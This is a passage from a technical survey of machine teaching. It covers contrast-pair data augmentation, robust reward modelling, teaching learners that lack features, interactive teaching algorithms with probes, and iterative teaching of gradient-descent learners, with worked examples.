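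Some of the losses have a simpler cause than a mismatch of features. On a topic classification task, the edits usually changed the label that a classifier predicted but often left the correct label unchanged, so the edited texts were mislabeled. The models also often added "not" and left the rest of the sentence alone, as the human editors had, and this frequently failed to produce the intended label. In the topic data, about 7% of the supposed edits were exact copies of the original. Overall accuracy improved when Wang, Nguyen and colleagues removed the copies and the texts in the wrong language.

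The learner in that study is still an old model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, reports a more favourable result with newer learners and a different task. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its further training. A reward model may learn to prefer long or neatly formatted answers because the answers people prefer often have those qualities. To counter this, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, while trying to keep everything else the same.

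Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and a reward model trained on the two versions may then credit the length. So Srivastava and colleagues added a second kind of training pair. They attached the same two answers to an unrelated question and labelled them a tie despite their different lengths, because neither answer was useful there.

The accuracy figures come from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer. RRM, the other augmentation method in the table, compares answers with ones written for other questions.

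| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Contrasts and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Most of the improvement over RRM came on safety and reasoning questions, and Qwen did slightly worse on the harder chat questions. With the largest Gemma model, the method also beat RRM on 21 of 23 tests that reworded the text or added irrelevant material without changing its meaning. Contrasts without ties did worse than every version that included some form of tie, as one would expect if other features change along with the edited one.

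Srivastava and colleagues also prove that the error of an idealised reward model grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. But the proof assumes that changing a real quality never changes a spurious one, and the ties were included to handle cases where it does. Their experiment also does not repeat Huang and colleagues' comparison with an equal amount of ordinary data.

Newer editors therefore still have the negation habit, and newer learners can benefit from contrasts when other data makes up for what the editor changes by accident. It is less certain whether newer learners also neglect useful features that nobody edited, because neither study trained models on one type of edit and tested them on another. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses contrast pairs to train models to answer questions, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such data has received limited attention.

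Users who can't retrain a model can apply the edits when they query it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that changes the misleading feature in the input and combines the model's predictions for the different versions. This substantially reduced the models' reliance on the feature, but the user has to know in advance which feature is misleading and what values it can take.

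## When the learner cannot represent the target

A contrast pair can only draw a learner's attention to a feature the learner has. If the target depends on a feature the learner lacks, the learner's class doesn't contain the target, and every rule in the class mislabels at least one item. A teacher who shows one such item for each rule leaves a consistent learner with no rule. For a finite class, this takes at most as many examples as there are rules, and often far fewer, because one example can eliminate many rules. Until the last rule is eliminated, the learner still has a rule that fits every example it has seen, so neither the teacher nor the learner has any sign that the class lacks the target.

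When no rule fits every example, most practical learners choose the one that makes the fewest errors on the examples, which is called minimising the training error. Jamieson (2010), in *Realizable Active Learning Notes*, defines the version space for such learners as the set of rules that could still have the lowest training error. If some rule in the class is never wrong, these are the rules that fit every example, as before.

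If every rule the learner can represent is sometimes wrong, the learner picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the examples. An error on an example shown twice counts twice, so the proportions of the examples affect which rule it picks, even though the teacher never meant them to convey anything.

### Three examples and a missing feature

Suppose a shop ships an order if the item is in stock (x1) and the customer has paid (x2). Items are in stock half the time and, independently, 90% of customers have paid. The learner is a program trained on past orders, and its only input feature is x1. The teacher doesn't know this and assumes that the program can learn any conjunction of the two features.

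The smallest teaching set for that assumed class has three examples, written with stock as the first digit and payment as the second: 11 positive, 10 negative and 01 negative. The actual learner has only four rules.

| Learner's rule | Errors on the three examples | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ship if in stock | 1 | 5% |
| Never ship | 1 | 45% |
| Always ship | 2 | 55% |
| Ship if out of stock | 2 | 95% |

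The learner sees 11 and 10 as the same item with opposite labels, so these two examples leave a consistent learner with no rule. For a learner that minimises training error, "ship if in stock", which is wrong about one order in 20, ties with "never ship", which is wrong about nine in 20.

Random examples teach the actual learner better than the near-miss set, even though that set is optimal for the assumed learner. If the learner breaks ties at random, its average error is 25% after the near-miss set and about 14% after three random orders. With ten random orders, "ship if in stock" wins without a tie about 97% of the time. A large random sample makes this almost certain, because paid orders for items in stock outnumber unpaid ones by nine to one.

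The near miss on payment causes the damage, because unpaid orders for items in stock make up 5% of all orders but a third of the lesson. If the teacher shows a second such order, "never ship" makes one error and "ship if in stock" makes two, so the learner adopts "never ship". If the teacher repeats the positive example instead, the learner adopts "ship if in stock". A teacher who thinks in terms of eliminating rules would consider both repetitions redundant.

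Extra features can make many more rules tie for the fewest errors. The earlier lesson with six features, whose target required the first two, used the examples 110000 and 111111 (positive) and 010000 and 100000 (negative). A learner that lacks only the second feature can't tell 110000 from 100000, so every rule it considers makes at least one error. Of its conjunctions, 31 make exactly one error, namely all those that require at least one of the five visible features to be present. One of the 31 is "the first feature is present", which is the best rule available. Another is "the third feature is present", which is unrelated to the target and is wrong half the time if that feature is present in half of all items.

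### Aiming for the best rule the learner has

If the learner cannot represent the target, the teacher can aim for the rule in the learner's class with the lowest true error rate. In the shop, the teacher can improve the lesson by leaving out an example and showing just two, 11 as positive and 01 as negative. Only "ship if in stock" fits both, so they also work for a consistent learner.

The same approach works for any finite set of items with two possible labels. Let b be the best rule in the class, and suppose the teacher shows all the items on which b agrees with the target, correctly labelled, and no others. Any other rule that fits these examples can differ from b only on items that b gets wrong. Since there are only two labels, that rule must be right wherever it differs from b, so it would have a lower error rate than b, which is impossible. These examples therefore always single out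 b, and finding the smallest set that does so is the usual covering problem with b in place of the target. But the learner never sees the items that b gets wrong, so it may conclude that b is perfect.

The teacher can leave those cases out only if it knows the learner's class. A teacher that doesn't might watch the learner and always show an item that the learner's current rule gets wrong. In the shop, this never ends. When the learner holds "ship if in stock", the only orders it gets wrong are unpaid ones for items in stock. The teacher shows these until the learner switches to "never ship", then shows paid orders until it switches back. If the target were in the class, the teacher would know to stop once the learner made no errors. Because it isn't, the teacher sees a rule with a 5% error rate and can't tell whether the learner's class contains a better one.

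Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, consider a teacher who knows neither the learner's algorithm nor its hypothesis class. Since the class may not contain the target, the teacher's goal is to make the learner converge to a best available approximation. Freitas Filho, one of the four researchers, describes this in a doctoral thesis, *Aprendizado com Restrição de Tempo* (2023), as extending a result of Dasgupta and colleagues for interactive teachers, which required the learner's class to contain the target. The thesis uses a generalised, online form of set cover, in which the items to be covered are revealed one at a time. This suits a teacher who has no list of rival hypotheses.

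Ordinary set cover is not enough for learners that count errors, because a single example no longer rules out a rival hypothesis. "Never ship" is not ruled out until it has made more errors than "ship if in stock", so the teacher has to balance the examples' effects on both error counts.

Even perfect teaching of this kind may achieve little. If the program had only payment data, its best rules would be "ship if paid" and "never ship", and both are wrong about 45% of orders. The near-miss set would still produce a tie, but this would do no harm because the program would have no better rule to choose.

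### Noticing that no rule fits

A learner may be able to detect the problem on its own. If labels are reliable, two identical-looking orders with opposite labels prove that the shop's rule depends on something the stock list doesn't show. The learner could respond by ignoring any example that none of its remaining rules can fit, but it would then keep whatever it learned first, which may be wrong. It would end up with "ship if in stock" if it saw the paid order for an in-stock item before the unpaid one, and with "never ship" if it saw the unpaid one first.

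*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a more gradual method for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The arm chooses its path using a weighted sum of features, such as its height above the table, and adjusts the weights after each push. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, but the arm has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, the arm will learn from the usual method to stay closer to the table.

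A check for contradictions would miss this, because the arm does have an explanation for the push. Bobu and colleagues test whether that explanation is plausible. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower it. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push u:

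β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, seven for an arm with seven joints. If the squared effort was 10 and 9 would have been enough, β is 3.5. If 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.4, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. It makes the full update if that probability is 1, no update if it is 0, and a partial update in between.

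To calibrate the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push the arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of a cup it was carrying. They then calculated β as if the robot knew only some of these features. β was close to zero when the robot lacked the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher on average when the robot had it. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the other features appreciably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned from them.

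A study with 12 participants then compared the cautious method with the usual one. The robot arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature needed to interpret the correction. In those tasks, the cautious method kept the arm's path significantly closer to the desired one. When the arm had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. These ratings are to be expected, since the method only keeps the arm from learning the wrong thing.

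The method assumes that people push efficiently, so the robot may discount a clumsy push even when it concerns a feature the robot knows. The calibration also requires a set of pushes whose purpose the researchers already know. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues cover demonstrations as well as pushes in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). In the 2018 paper, they call the method a first step. They say that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that a single correction provides very little data for this.

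### Supplying the missing feature

A teacher may be able to add the missing feature instead. If the program had the payment records, its hypothesis class would match the assumed one, and the original three examples would teach the target exactly. Its error cannot fall below 5% without those records, however many orders it is given.

How much a feature helps depends on which features the learner already has. Without stock or payment data, a program could do no better than "never ship", which has an error of 45%. Adding only payments would leave the error at 45%, while adding only stock would cut it to 5%.

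Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study this choice for learners that imitate behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. In their model, the reward for being in a state is a weighted sum of the state's features. The learner sees only some of those features, or some combinations of them. It tries to match the teacher's totals for what it sees, counting later steps less.

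Their simplest example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At each step, the agent must move one cell left or right. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, which averages 0.75 per step in the long run. But suppose the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. Going to the left-hand end and alternating between the first two cells looks exactly the same to this learner and averages −0.75.

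The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating worse behavior. If it goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, it averages 0.25. The learner may misread this and alternate between the third and second cells, which averages −0.25. As in the shop, the best lesson for a learner with the teacher's features is a poor choice for a learner without them, at least in the worst case.

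Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk:

ρ = the largest value of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Here w* is the vector of true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and A is the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner sees. If Av = 0, the learner can't detect a change in the true features along v. The teaching risk ρ is therefore the length of the part of w* that is invisible to the learner. It is 0 if the learner can see everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can see none of it. If the learner and teacher have exactly the same totals for the features the learner sees, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their vectors of true feature totals.

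With five cells and a learner that sees only the middle one, ρ is 1, because the middle cell has no weight in the reward. Letting the learner see the right-hand cell as well reduces ρ to 0.77, and adding the left-hand cell reduces it to 0.45. The bound is far too pessimistic once the learner sees the right-hand cell. The best policy visits that cell more than any other policy can, so a learner that matches the teacher's visits to it must be following the best policy. Haug and colleagues also found in simulations that learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high.

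They also prove, under a technical assumption about the set of possible behaviours, that if ρ is above zero, the teacher's best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can consider. A learner that discounts inefficient-looking behaviour, as the cautious robot does, might therefore discount a perfect demonstration.

Haug and colleagues' teaching method adds one feature per round, choosing the one that reduces ρ the most, and the learner then trains on the demonstrations again. If the teacher could add any feature, it would add the reward itself and finish in one round. They rule this out by giving the teacher a fixed list of features, since a robot can carry only certain sensors and a person can use only features simple enough to grasp.

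The experiments used grids of 400 cells with 100 true features, and the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. Over 100 runs, the method did significantly better than adding features at random. A teacher that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better still, but it took much longer and had to know the learner's algorithm.

Picking one feature at a time works here because the reward is a weighted sum, so if a group of features lowers the teaching risk, at least one of them lowers it alone. Other kinds of target don't have this property. If the shop shipped an order when exactly one of two conditions held, and each held independently half the time, adding either feature alone would leave the learner's error at 50%, but adding both would eliminate it. A teacher that judged features one at a time would have no reason to add either.

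The greedy teacher needs to know exactly which features the learner lacks, though not how the learner learns. A teacher who is wrong about the learner's features doesn't know which ones are missing. In the shop example, a teacher who believes the program already has the payment records has no reason to supply them.

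## Testing the learner between examples

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's hypothesis class can test the learner to see what it gets wrong. If the teacher must choose all its examples in advance, it may have to show every item, even when two would be enough for a teacher who knew the class. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that an interactive teacher can manage with far fewer. Their method assumes only that the learner is consistent, that its class contains the target, and that the teacher knows an upper limit on the number of rules in the class.

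Teaching proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the learner gives the teacher its current rule as a black box, so the teacher can't see how the rule works but can query its prediction for any item. These queries, called probes, carry no labels, so the learner learns nothing from them. The teacher compares the predictions with the target and decides which mistakes to correct.

### Choosing which mistakes to correct

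The simplest interactive teacher corrects one of the learner's mistakes in each round. This always succeeds eventually, because each example eliminates at least the learner's current rule, but it can be very slow. Suppose the learner considers the target and 1,000 rivals, and each rival is wrong about 100 items. All the rivals get one of these items wrong, and each rival's other 99 mistakes are unique to it. The shared item alone would teach the target. A teacher who picks mistakes at random has a 1 in 100 chance of showing it in each round, so it needs about 100 examples on average. A teacher who never picks it needs 1,000.

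The algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues tracks which items the learner repeatedly gets wrong. Let m be the number of items, N the upper limit on the number of rules, and δ the chance of failure the teacher accepts.

1. Give every item a weight of 1/m.
2. Give every item a random threshold, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ = ln(N/δ). The average threshold is 1/λ.
3. Probe the learner's current rule on every item and list its mistakes. If there are none, stop.
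4. While the listed mistakes weigh less than 1 in total, double the weight of each one. When an item's weight passes its threshold for the first time, show the learner that item with its correct label.
5. Let the learner choose a new rule that fits all the examples, and return to step 3.

The example above has 99,001 items. With δ = 0.1, the average threshold is about 0.11. The first rival's 100 mistakes have a total weight of 0.001, and ten doublings raise each one to about 0.01. On average, nine of the 100 pass their thresholds, and the shared item has a 9% chance of being among them. If the shared item doesn't pass, the learner moves to a second rival. The shared item now weighs about 1,000 times as much as any of that rival's other mistakes. Seven more doublings raise its weight to 1.3, and by then the teacher has almost certainly shown it. The lesson takes about 11 examples on average.

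### A covering problem with a hidden list

Without a list of rivals, the teacher's covering problem becomes online set cover, where each rival must be covered before the next one appears. The rivals are the learner's successive rules, and the teacher probes the learner to find which items would eliminate its current rule. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore adapted an online set cover algorithm by Alon and others.

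The proof bounds the number of doubling steps using the smallest teaching set, which has t items and which the teacher doesn't know. Every wrong rule misjudges at least one of these items, because otherwise the set would not rule it out. Each doubling step therefore doubles the weight of at least one of the t items. An item's weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, because the teacher doubles weights only when the misjudged items have a total weight below 1. Each item's weight can therefore double at most lg(2m) times, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, so the teacher makes at most t lg(2m) doubling steps.

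The weights of all the items add up to 1 at the start, and each doubling step adds less than 1, so the final total is at most 1 + t lg(2m). With exponential thresholds, raising an item's weight by w gives it at most a λw chance of passing its threshold at that point. The expected number of examples is therefore at most λ times the final total:

(1 + t lg(2m)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

The teacher would get stuck if the learner held a wrong rule whose mistakes already had a total weight of 1 or more, because the teacher would then not double any weights. The learner can still hold such a rule only if none of the examples the rule gets wrong has passed its threshold. For each such rule, the probability of this is at most e^(−λ), which equals δ/N. With at most N rules, the probability that it happens for any of them is at most δ.

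This last step needs care because the learner's next rule depends on the examples it has seen, and those depend on the random thresholds. Freitas Filho notes that the original analysis of online set cover does not allow for such dependence. Dasgupta and colleagues thank Eduardo Laber, Freitas Filho's supervisor, for pointing out that their first proof of this step was sloppy. Their published version deals with the dependence, as does a separate proof by Freitas Filho.

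### What the bound is worth

Decision stumps on a single unknown feature have t = 2, and they can label m items in at most m + 1 ways. With δ = 0.1, the bound gives these figures:

| Items | Expected examples, at most | Rounds with a wrong rule, at most | Probes in those rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 113 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 211 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 340 | 28 | 280,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 41 | 41 million |

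The bound is no help for 100 items, since the teacher could show all 100. For 10,000 items, it guarantees that the teacher needs at most 340 examples on average, while an oblivious teacher may need all 10,000.

A lesson can take far fewer examples than the bound allows. In the shared-item example, the bound is 171, but the lesson takes about 11 examples. In the family of stumps that forces an oblivious teacher to show every item, a teacher who showed one mistake per round would need at most six examples, because the items take at most six different values on any one feature.

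The interactive teacher saves examples by probing the learner many times. With 10,000 items, it may ask 280,000 questions to avoid giving most of the labelled examples, whereas an oblivious teacher gives all 10,000 and asks nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider the algorithm better suited to teaching machines than people.

A better algorithm might ask fewer questions, but in some cases the teacher must either ask about each item or give it as an example. Suppose the visitor to the berry wood suspects one kind of berry, and the guide doesn't know which. One assurance about that kind would be enough, but any kind the guide neither asks about nor vouches for may be the one the visitor suspects. With twelve kinds, the guide may have to ask twelve questions and then give one assurance, instead of giving twelve assurances. Interaction then reduces the number of examples but not the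 total number of questions and examples, so it helps only if a question takes much less effort than an example.

The algorithm also stops as soon as the learner holds the target, even if wrong rules remain in its version space. A learner might hold the target by luck before seeing any examples. Stopping early is good enough for this learner, but another learner with the same hypothesis class could see the same examples and end up with a different rule.

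### Asking how sure the learner is

Dasgupta and colleagues describe a second method for learners that can report doubt. The learner answers a probe with a label only if every rule in its version space gives that label, and otherwise says it is unsure. A program can check this by trying to fit its examples twice, once with the probe labelled positive and once with it labelled negative. If both attempts succeed, the program is unsure.

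The teacher goes through the items once in random order and shows the label of each item the learner is unsure about. This takes one probe per item, and the teacher doesn't need to know how many rules the class contains. When the teacher finishes, the learner is sure of every item, so the examples form a true teaching set.

The number of examples depends on how widely the nearly correct rules disagree with the target. Let Δ(h) be the set of items that rule h gets wrong. The disagreement coefficient is

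θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of |all items in Δ(h) for some h with |Δ(h)| ≤ r| / r.

θ is the number of items that at least one rule with at most r mistakes gets wrong, divided by r. For thresholds on a line, θ is 2. A threshold with r mistakes misclassifies the r points nearest the boundary on one side, so all such thresholds together misclassify at most 2r points. For single-item rules, θ equals the number of items, because each rule makes one mistake but together their mistakes cover every item.

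The expected number of examples is at most 2 + θ ln(m) ln(mN), which is 341 for thresholds on 10,000 points. The actual average is about 18 if the boundary is in the middle, because the teacher shows a point only if it is closer to the boundary than all earlier points on the same side. With 5,000 points in random order on each side, this happens about nine times per side.

A threshold learner that chose its own questions would need at most 14 labels, so the teacher's knowledge of the target helps little here. The method copies an active learning algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, in which the learner asks for a label whenever it is unsure. The teacher uses the target only to supply labels. A learner that can report exactly when it is unsure could choose the examples itself and get the labels from anyone who knows them.

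Dasgupta and colleagues call this kind of probe less reasonable for human learners, who usually can't check every rule they might believe. They suggest a weaker version in which a person answers "unsure" only if there is substantial disagreement among the rules they find plausible.

*Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adds a teacher to a related kind of active learning, in which the learner discards rules that make too many errors. The teacher tells the learner how much its current best rule disagrees with a reference rule, which lets it discard rules sooner. Without the teacher, the learner's error is bounded by the error of the best available rule plus 4Δ, where Δ is a margin that shrinks as more data arrive. A good reference rule reduces the 4Δ to about 2Δ. The bound on the number of labels improves less. Its main term, proportional to the amount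 of data and to the error of the best or reference rule, keeps the same constant factor, and only a smaller term falls, by about a quarter. These results concern a learner that asks for labels, so they don't improve the bound for a teacher choosing examples for an unknown learner.

### Shrinking a training set

A teacher of this kind can also shrink a training set by finding a small subset that gives a learner nearly the same accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues tested their first algorithm this way on support vector machines, using synthetic datasets of 4,000 two-dimensional points arranged as moons, circles or mixtures. For one set of moons, the teacher found 19 examples, while a machine trained on all 4,000 points had 123 support vectors, the points that determine where the boundary lies. The teacher released its examples in five batches, and accuracy passed 75% after the first two examples.

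On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the teacher chose 4,445 examples, compared with 32,320 support vectors. All but 88 of the chosen examples were support vectors.

These comparisons favour the teacher because it stopped once the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of what it achieved with all the data, whereas the support vectors alone reproduce the full classifier. Even with all the data, the learner did not reach 100% accuracy on the MNIST training set, so no rule it could learn fitted every label and the theorem doesn't apply.

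A random sample would be a more demanding comparison than the support vectors. Cicalese and colleagues compared their version of the teacher with one that sent random examples, using 12 real datasets and two learners based on decision trees. Their teacher needed significantly fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

Using fewer examples may not save computing time, because the learner retrains in every round. In *Time-Constrained Learning*, Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022) consider a learner whose training time grows with the square of the number of examples. If training on n examples takes n² steps, a teacher limited to a million steps could train the learner once on 1,000 examples. If the teacher instead starts with one example and adds one per round, it reaches 143 examples before the steps run out, or 512 if it doubles the training set each round.

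Filho and colleagues tested five learners on 20 datasets, giving each teacher as much time as the learner would need to train once on all the data. The set-cover teacher was less accurate than one that sent increasingly large random batches. Their teacher consistently beat both. It doubles the training set in each round, and about a fifth of the new examples are items the learner gets wrong. The rest are random, which keeps the mix of examples close to the real data and guards against the kind of imbalance that misled the learner in the shop example.

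### Learners that are easier to teach

The original algorithm requires an upper limit on the number of rules, and a teacher may not know one. Cicalese and colleagues start with a guess of 4 and square it whenever the algorithm gets stuck, giving 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The number of examples depends on the logarithm of the guess. Squaring the guess doubles its logarithm, so all the failed attempts together use no more examples than the last attempt. The total still grows in proportion to t · log m · log n, where n is the true number of rules.

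This bound applies to a learner that always picks whichever consistent rule is worst for the teacher. Freitas Filho's 2023 thesis still gives this bound for such learners, but also proves better bounds for two less adversarial kinds of learner.

The first kind of learner changes its rule smoothly. When an example contradicts its rule, it moves to the consistent rule that changes the fewest labels. Freitas Filho shows that, under a suitable teacher, no later rule makes more than four times as many mistakes as the first. The teacher can therefore give every item a larger starting weight, based on the number of mistakes in the first rule, and needs fewer doublings. That number replaces the number of items in the bound. With a million items and a learner that starts out wrong about 100 of them, the limit on how often an item's weight can double falls from about 21 to about 8.

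The second kind of learner picks a consistent rule at random and can do so as many times as the teacher asks. The teacher requests a batch of these rules and shows the item that the largest number of them get wrong. The batch stands in for the hidden list of rivals, so this approximates the greedy method a fully informed teacher would use. The number of examples grows as t · log(n + m). If P ≠ NP, no efficient teacher can guarantee slower growth when there are more rules than items, even if it knows the class. But the learner has to produce a similar number of random rules in every round, and the teacher has to test each one.

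Any of these methods may leave unnecessary examples in the final set. The teacher can find them by reversing one label and asking the learner to start again with the altered set. If some rule fits the altered set, only the original label was ruling that rule out, so the example must stay. If no rule fits, the teacher can drop the example. With two possible labels, this test takes one extra round per example. It works for a program that can forget its earlier training, but people can't forget on request.

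### Knowing when to stop if no rule is right

If the target isn't in the learner's class, the original algorithm has no stopping point, as in the shop example. Cicalese and colleagues solve this problem for learners that minimise their errors on the examples.

Suppose the learner's rule makes five mistakes on the examples shown so far. The learner chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on those examples, so every rule in its class makes at least five mistakes overall. If probing finds no mistakes among the remaining items, no rule in the class makes fewer mistakes overall than the current one.

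A batch of 100 orders from the shop might contain 45 paid and 5 unpaid orders for items in stock, plus 50 orders for items out of stock. The teacher can show all five unpaid orders for items in stock, six of the paid ones and one order for an item out of stock. "Ship if in stock" makes five mistakes on these twelve examples, and each of the other three rules makes at least six, so the learner adopts "ship if in stock". The teacher can see that this rule makes no other mistakes in the batch.

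A teacher that doesn't know the class will need more than 12 examples. In general, let k be the number of mistakes the best rule makes, and let t_k be the size of the smallest set of examples on which every worse rule makes at least k + 1 mistakes. The number of examples the teacher needs grows as t_k · log m · log(m + n). For the shop, t_k is 12. When the target is in the class, k is 0 and t_k is the size of the ordinary teaching set.

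### Watching a learner whose class is known

Interaction saves examples in these results because the teacher doesn't know the learner's class. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) prove that a teacher who does know the class gains nothing by watching a learner that may hold any rule consistent with the examples so far. The teacher has to eliminate every incorrect rule, whichever one the learner currently holds. Watching also gains nothing when the learner ranks its rules in a fixed order of preference and the teacher knows that order.

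Testing the learner between examples can help if its preferences among rules depend on its current rule and some of those rules are tied. Without ties, the teacher could predict every rule the learner would adopt and choose all the examples in advance.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which the target marks one or two rectangles as positive. The learner usually keeps the same number of rectangles and moves as few of their edges as it can. If the learner's first rule marks s cells as positive, the best teacher who plans in advance needs more examples than the best teacher who watches the learner, by a factor that grows at least as fast as s/log s. This factor is on the order of 100 when s is 1,000.

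In another of their examples, the learner searches for one location on an n-by-n grid, like a robot searching for its goal, and the teacher can only tell it which locations are wrong. The learner moves to a nearby location that is still possible. Here, watching the learner saves a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n.

### Asking for a number

A probe is much more informative when the learner's whole state is a single number. The teacher who mistook an averaging learner's initial guess of 6 for a 4 needed 19 examples to bring it close to the true mean of 5. If the teacher had first asked the learner for its guess, it would have needed only one example, the number 4, which the learner would have averaged with 6 to get 5.

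Melo, Guerra and Lopes analyse this approach in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*. Their teacher asks for the learner's estimate before each example and then picks a number that should cancel the remaining error. Although the answers contain random noise and the learner may not update its estimate as the teacher assumes, asking still makes the error shrink faster on average. In a simulation where the teacher was wrong about the learner's starting point, four examples with questions reduced the error as much as 20 examples without them.

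They also tested the approach on 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an unnamed American city. The true average was $500, $1,000 or $1,500, and each student tried all three. In every round, the student guessed the average and then saw an example rent. This continued until the guess was within $50 of the true average or 30 rounds had passed.

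One group saw rents calculated from each student's latest guess. The second saw rents drawn at random around the true average. For the third, the teacher estimated each student's initial belief from the first three guesses and ignored the rest. All three groups could learn the average within 30 rounds, but the first group's guesses were significantly better than both other groups' after eight rounds and after 30. The third group did only slightly better than the second, so a teacher with a poor model of its students gained little from choosing the examples.

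All three groups answered a question in every round, so the first group's advantage came from how the teacher used the answers. It also came from false examples, which the teacher described as real rents but invented to pull each guess towards the average. A teacher limited to real rents could still choose high or low ones to correct a guess, but it might not find one at exactly the right price.

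Most learners can't be described by a single number, and the teacher may see only their behaviour. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) studies a learner that infers goals from demonstrations. The teacher can't see the learner's model or policy. It can only pick a starting state and watch what the learner does from there, so it has to choose informative starting states and infer the policy from a few trials. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher asks questions to estimate the state of a learner that describes examples using different features from its own.

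## Teaching a gradient learner that uses different features

Neural networks and many simpler programs learn by gradient descent. Such a learner holds one set of numerical parameters and adjusts it slightly after each example, in the direction that reduces its error. A teacher who can predict each adjustment can choose examples that bring the learner to the target quickly. But the adjustment depends on the features the learner uses to represent the example, so a teacher who is wrong about those features will also mispredict the adjustment.

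### One step per example

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, begin with a teacher and a learner that share the same features. The learner predicts the number w·x from the features x and its parameters w. After each example it takes one step,

w_new = w − ηg.

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient g is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the learner's error on that example fastest, so the learner moves the opposite way. If the target has parameters w*, the squared distance to it becomes

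‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(w − w*)·g.

The teacher can't change the first term, so it picks the example that minimizes the sum of the other two. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example, because it is large when the learner gets the example badly wrong. A difficult example causes a long step, which may overshoot. They call (w − w*)·g the usefulness, which is large when the step points towards the target. The teacher therefore looks for examples that are useful but not too difficult. Gradients are usually large at the start of a lesson, so the teacher tends to begin with easy examples and move on to harder ones.

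Suppose a learner has to predict the cost of a picture frame from its height and width in metres. The correct rule charges $10 per metre of height and $10 per metre of width. The learner starts with both prices at zero, its learning rate is 0.5, and its loss is half the squared error. The teacher shows it a frame one metre high and one metre wide that costs $20. The learner predicts $0, so it raises each price by 0.5 × 20 × 1 = $10 and learns the rule from one example.

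This frame's features, (1, 1), lie along the remaining error, so the two prices move in the right proportion. Its size makes η‖x‖² equal to 1, so the step is exactly long enough to remove that error. If the teacher could only use smaller examples in the same direction, with η‖x‖² at 0.1, each would remove a tenth of the remaining error, and 44 of them would bring it below 1% of its starting size. Random examples of the same size correct only the part of the error that lies along them, so with 24 features the learner would need about 1,160 of them to reduce the typical error as far.

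Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to bring the learner within a distance ε of the target grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, if the teacher can construct any example up to some size. The result holds for the usual losses of regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. A teacher limited to a pool of items can do nearly as well if it can rescale them and the items point in enough different directions.

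The teacher only looks one step ahead, so it may not find the best sequence. It can't check every sequence, because a pool of 1,000 items gives 10³⁰ sequences of ten. To guarantee that their teacher is never slower than random examples, Liu and colleagues must also assume that if one learner is closer to the target than another, it will still be at least as close after each receives its best next example. This holds for regression learners if the teacher can use every example up to a given size.

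In the experiments, both the choice of examples and their order mattered. A learner that trained on the teacher's examples in the ordinary way converged more slowly than one that received them in the teacher's order.

### How the feature map changes the step

Now suppose the learner records height in feet and width in metres, and the teacher doesn't know this. The learner sees the same square frame as (3.28, 1). It raises its price for height to 0.5 × 20 × 3.28 = $32.80 a foot, or about $108 a metre, and its price for width to $10 a metre. The teacher expected a height price of $10 a metre, but the lesson has left the learner much further from the target than before.

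The same thing happens with any linear change of features. Let G be the matrix that turns the teacher's features x into the learner's features Gx. The learner predicts w·Gx, which equals (Gᵀw)·x, so its parameters in the teacher's features are v = Gᵀw. The teacher's goal is to move v to its target, v*.

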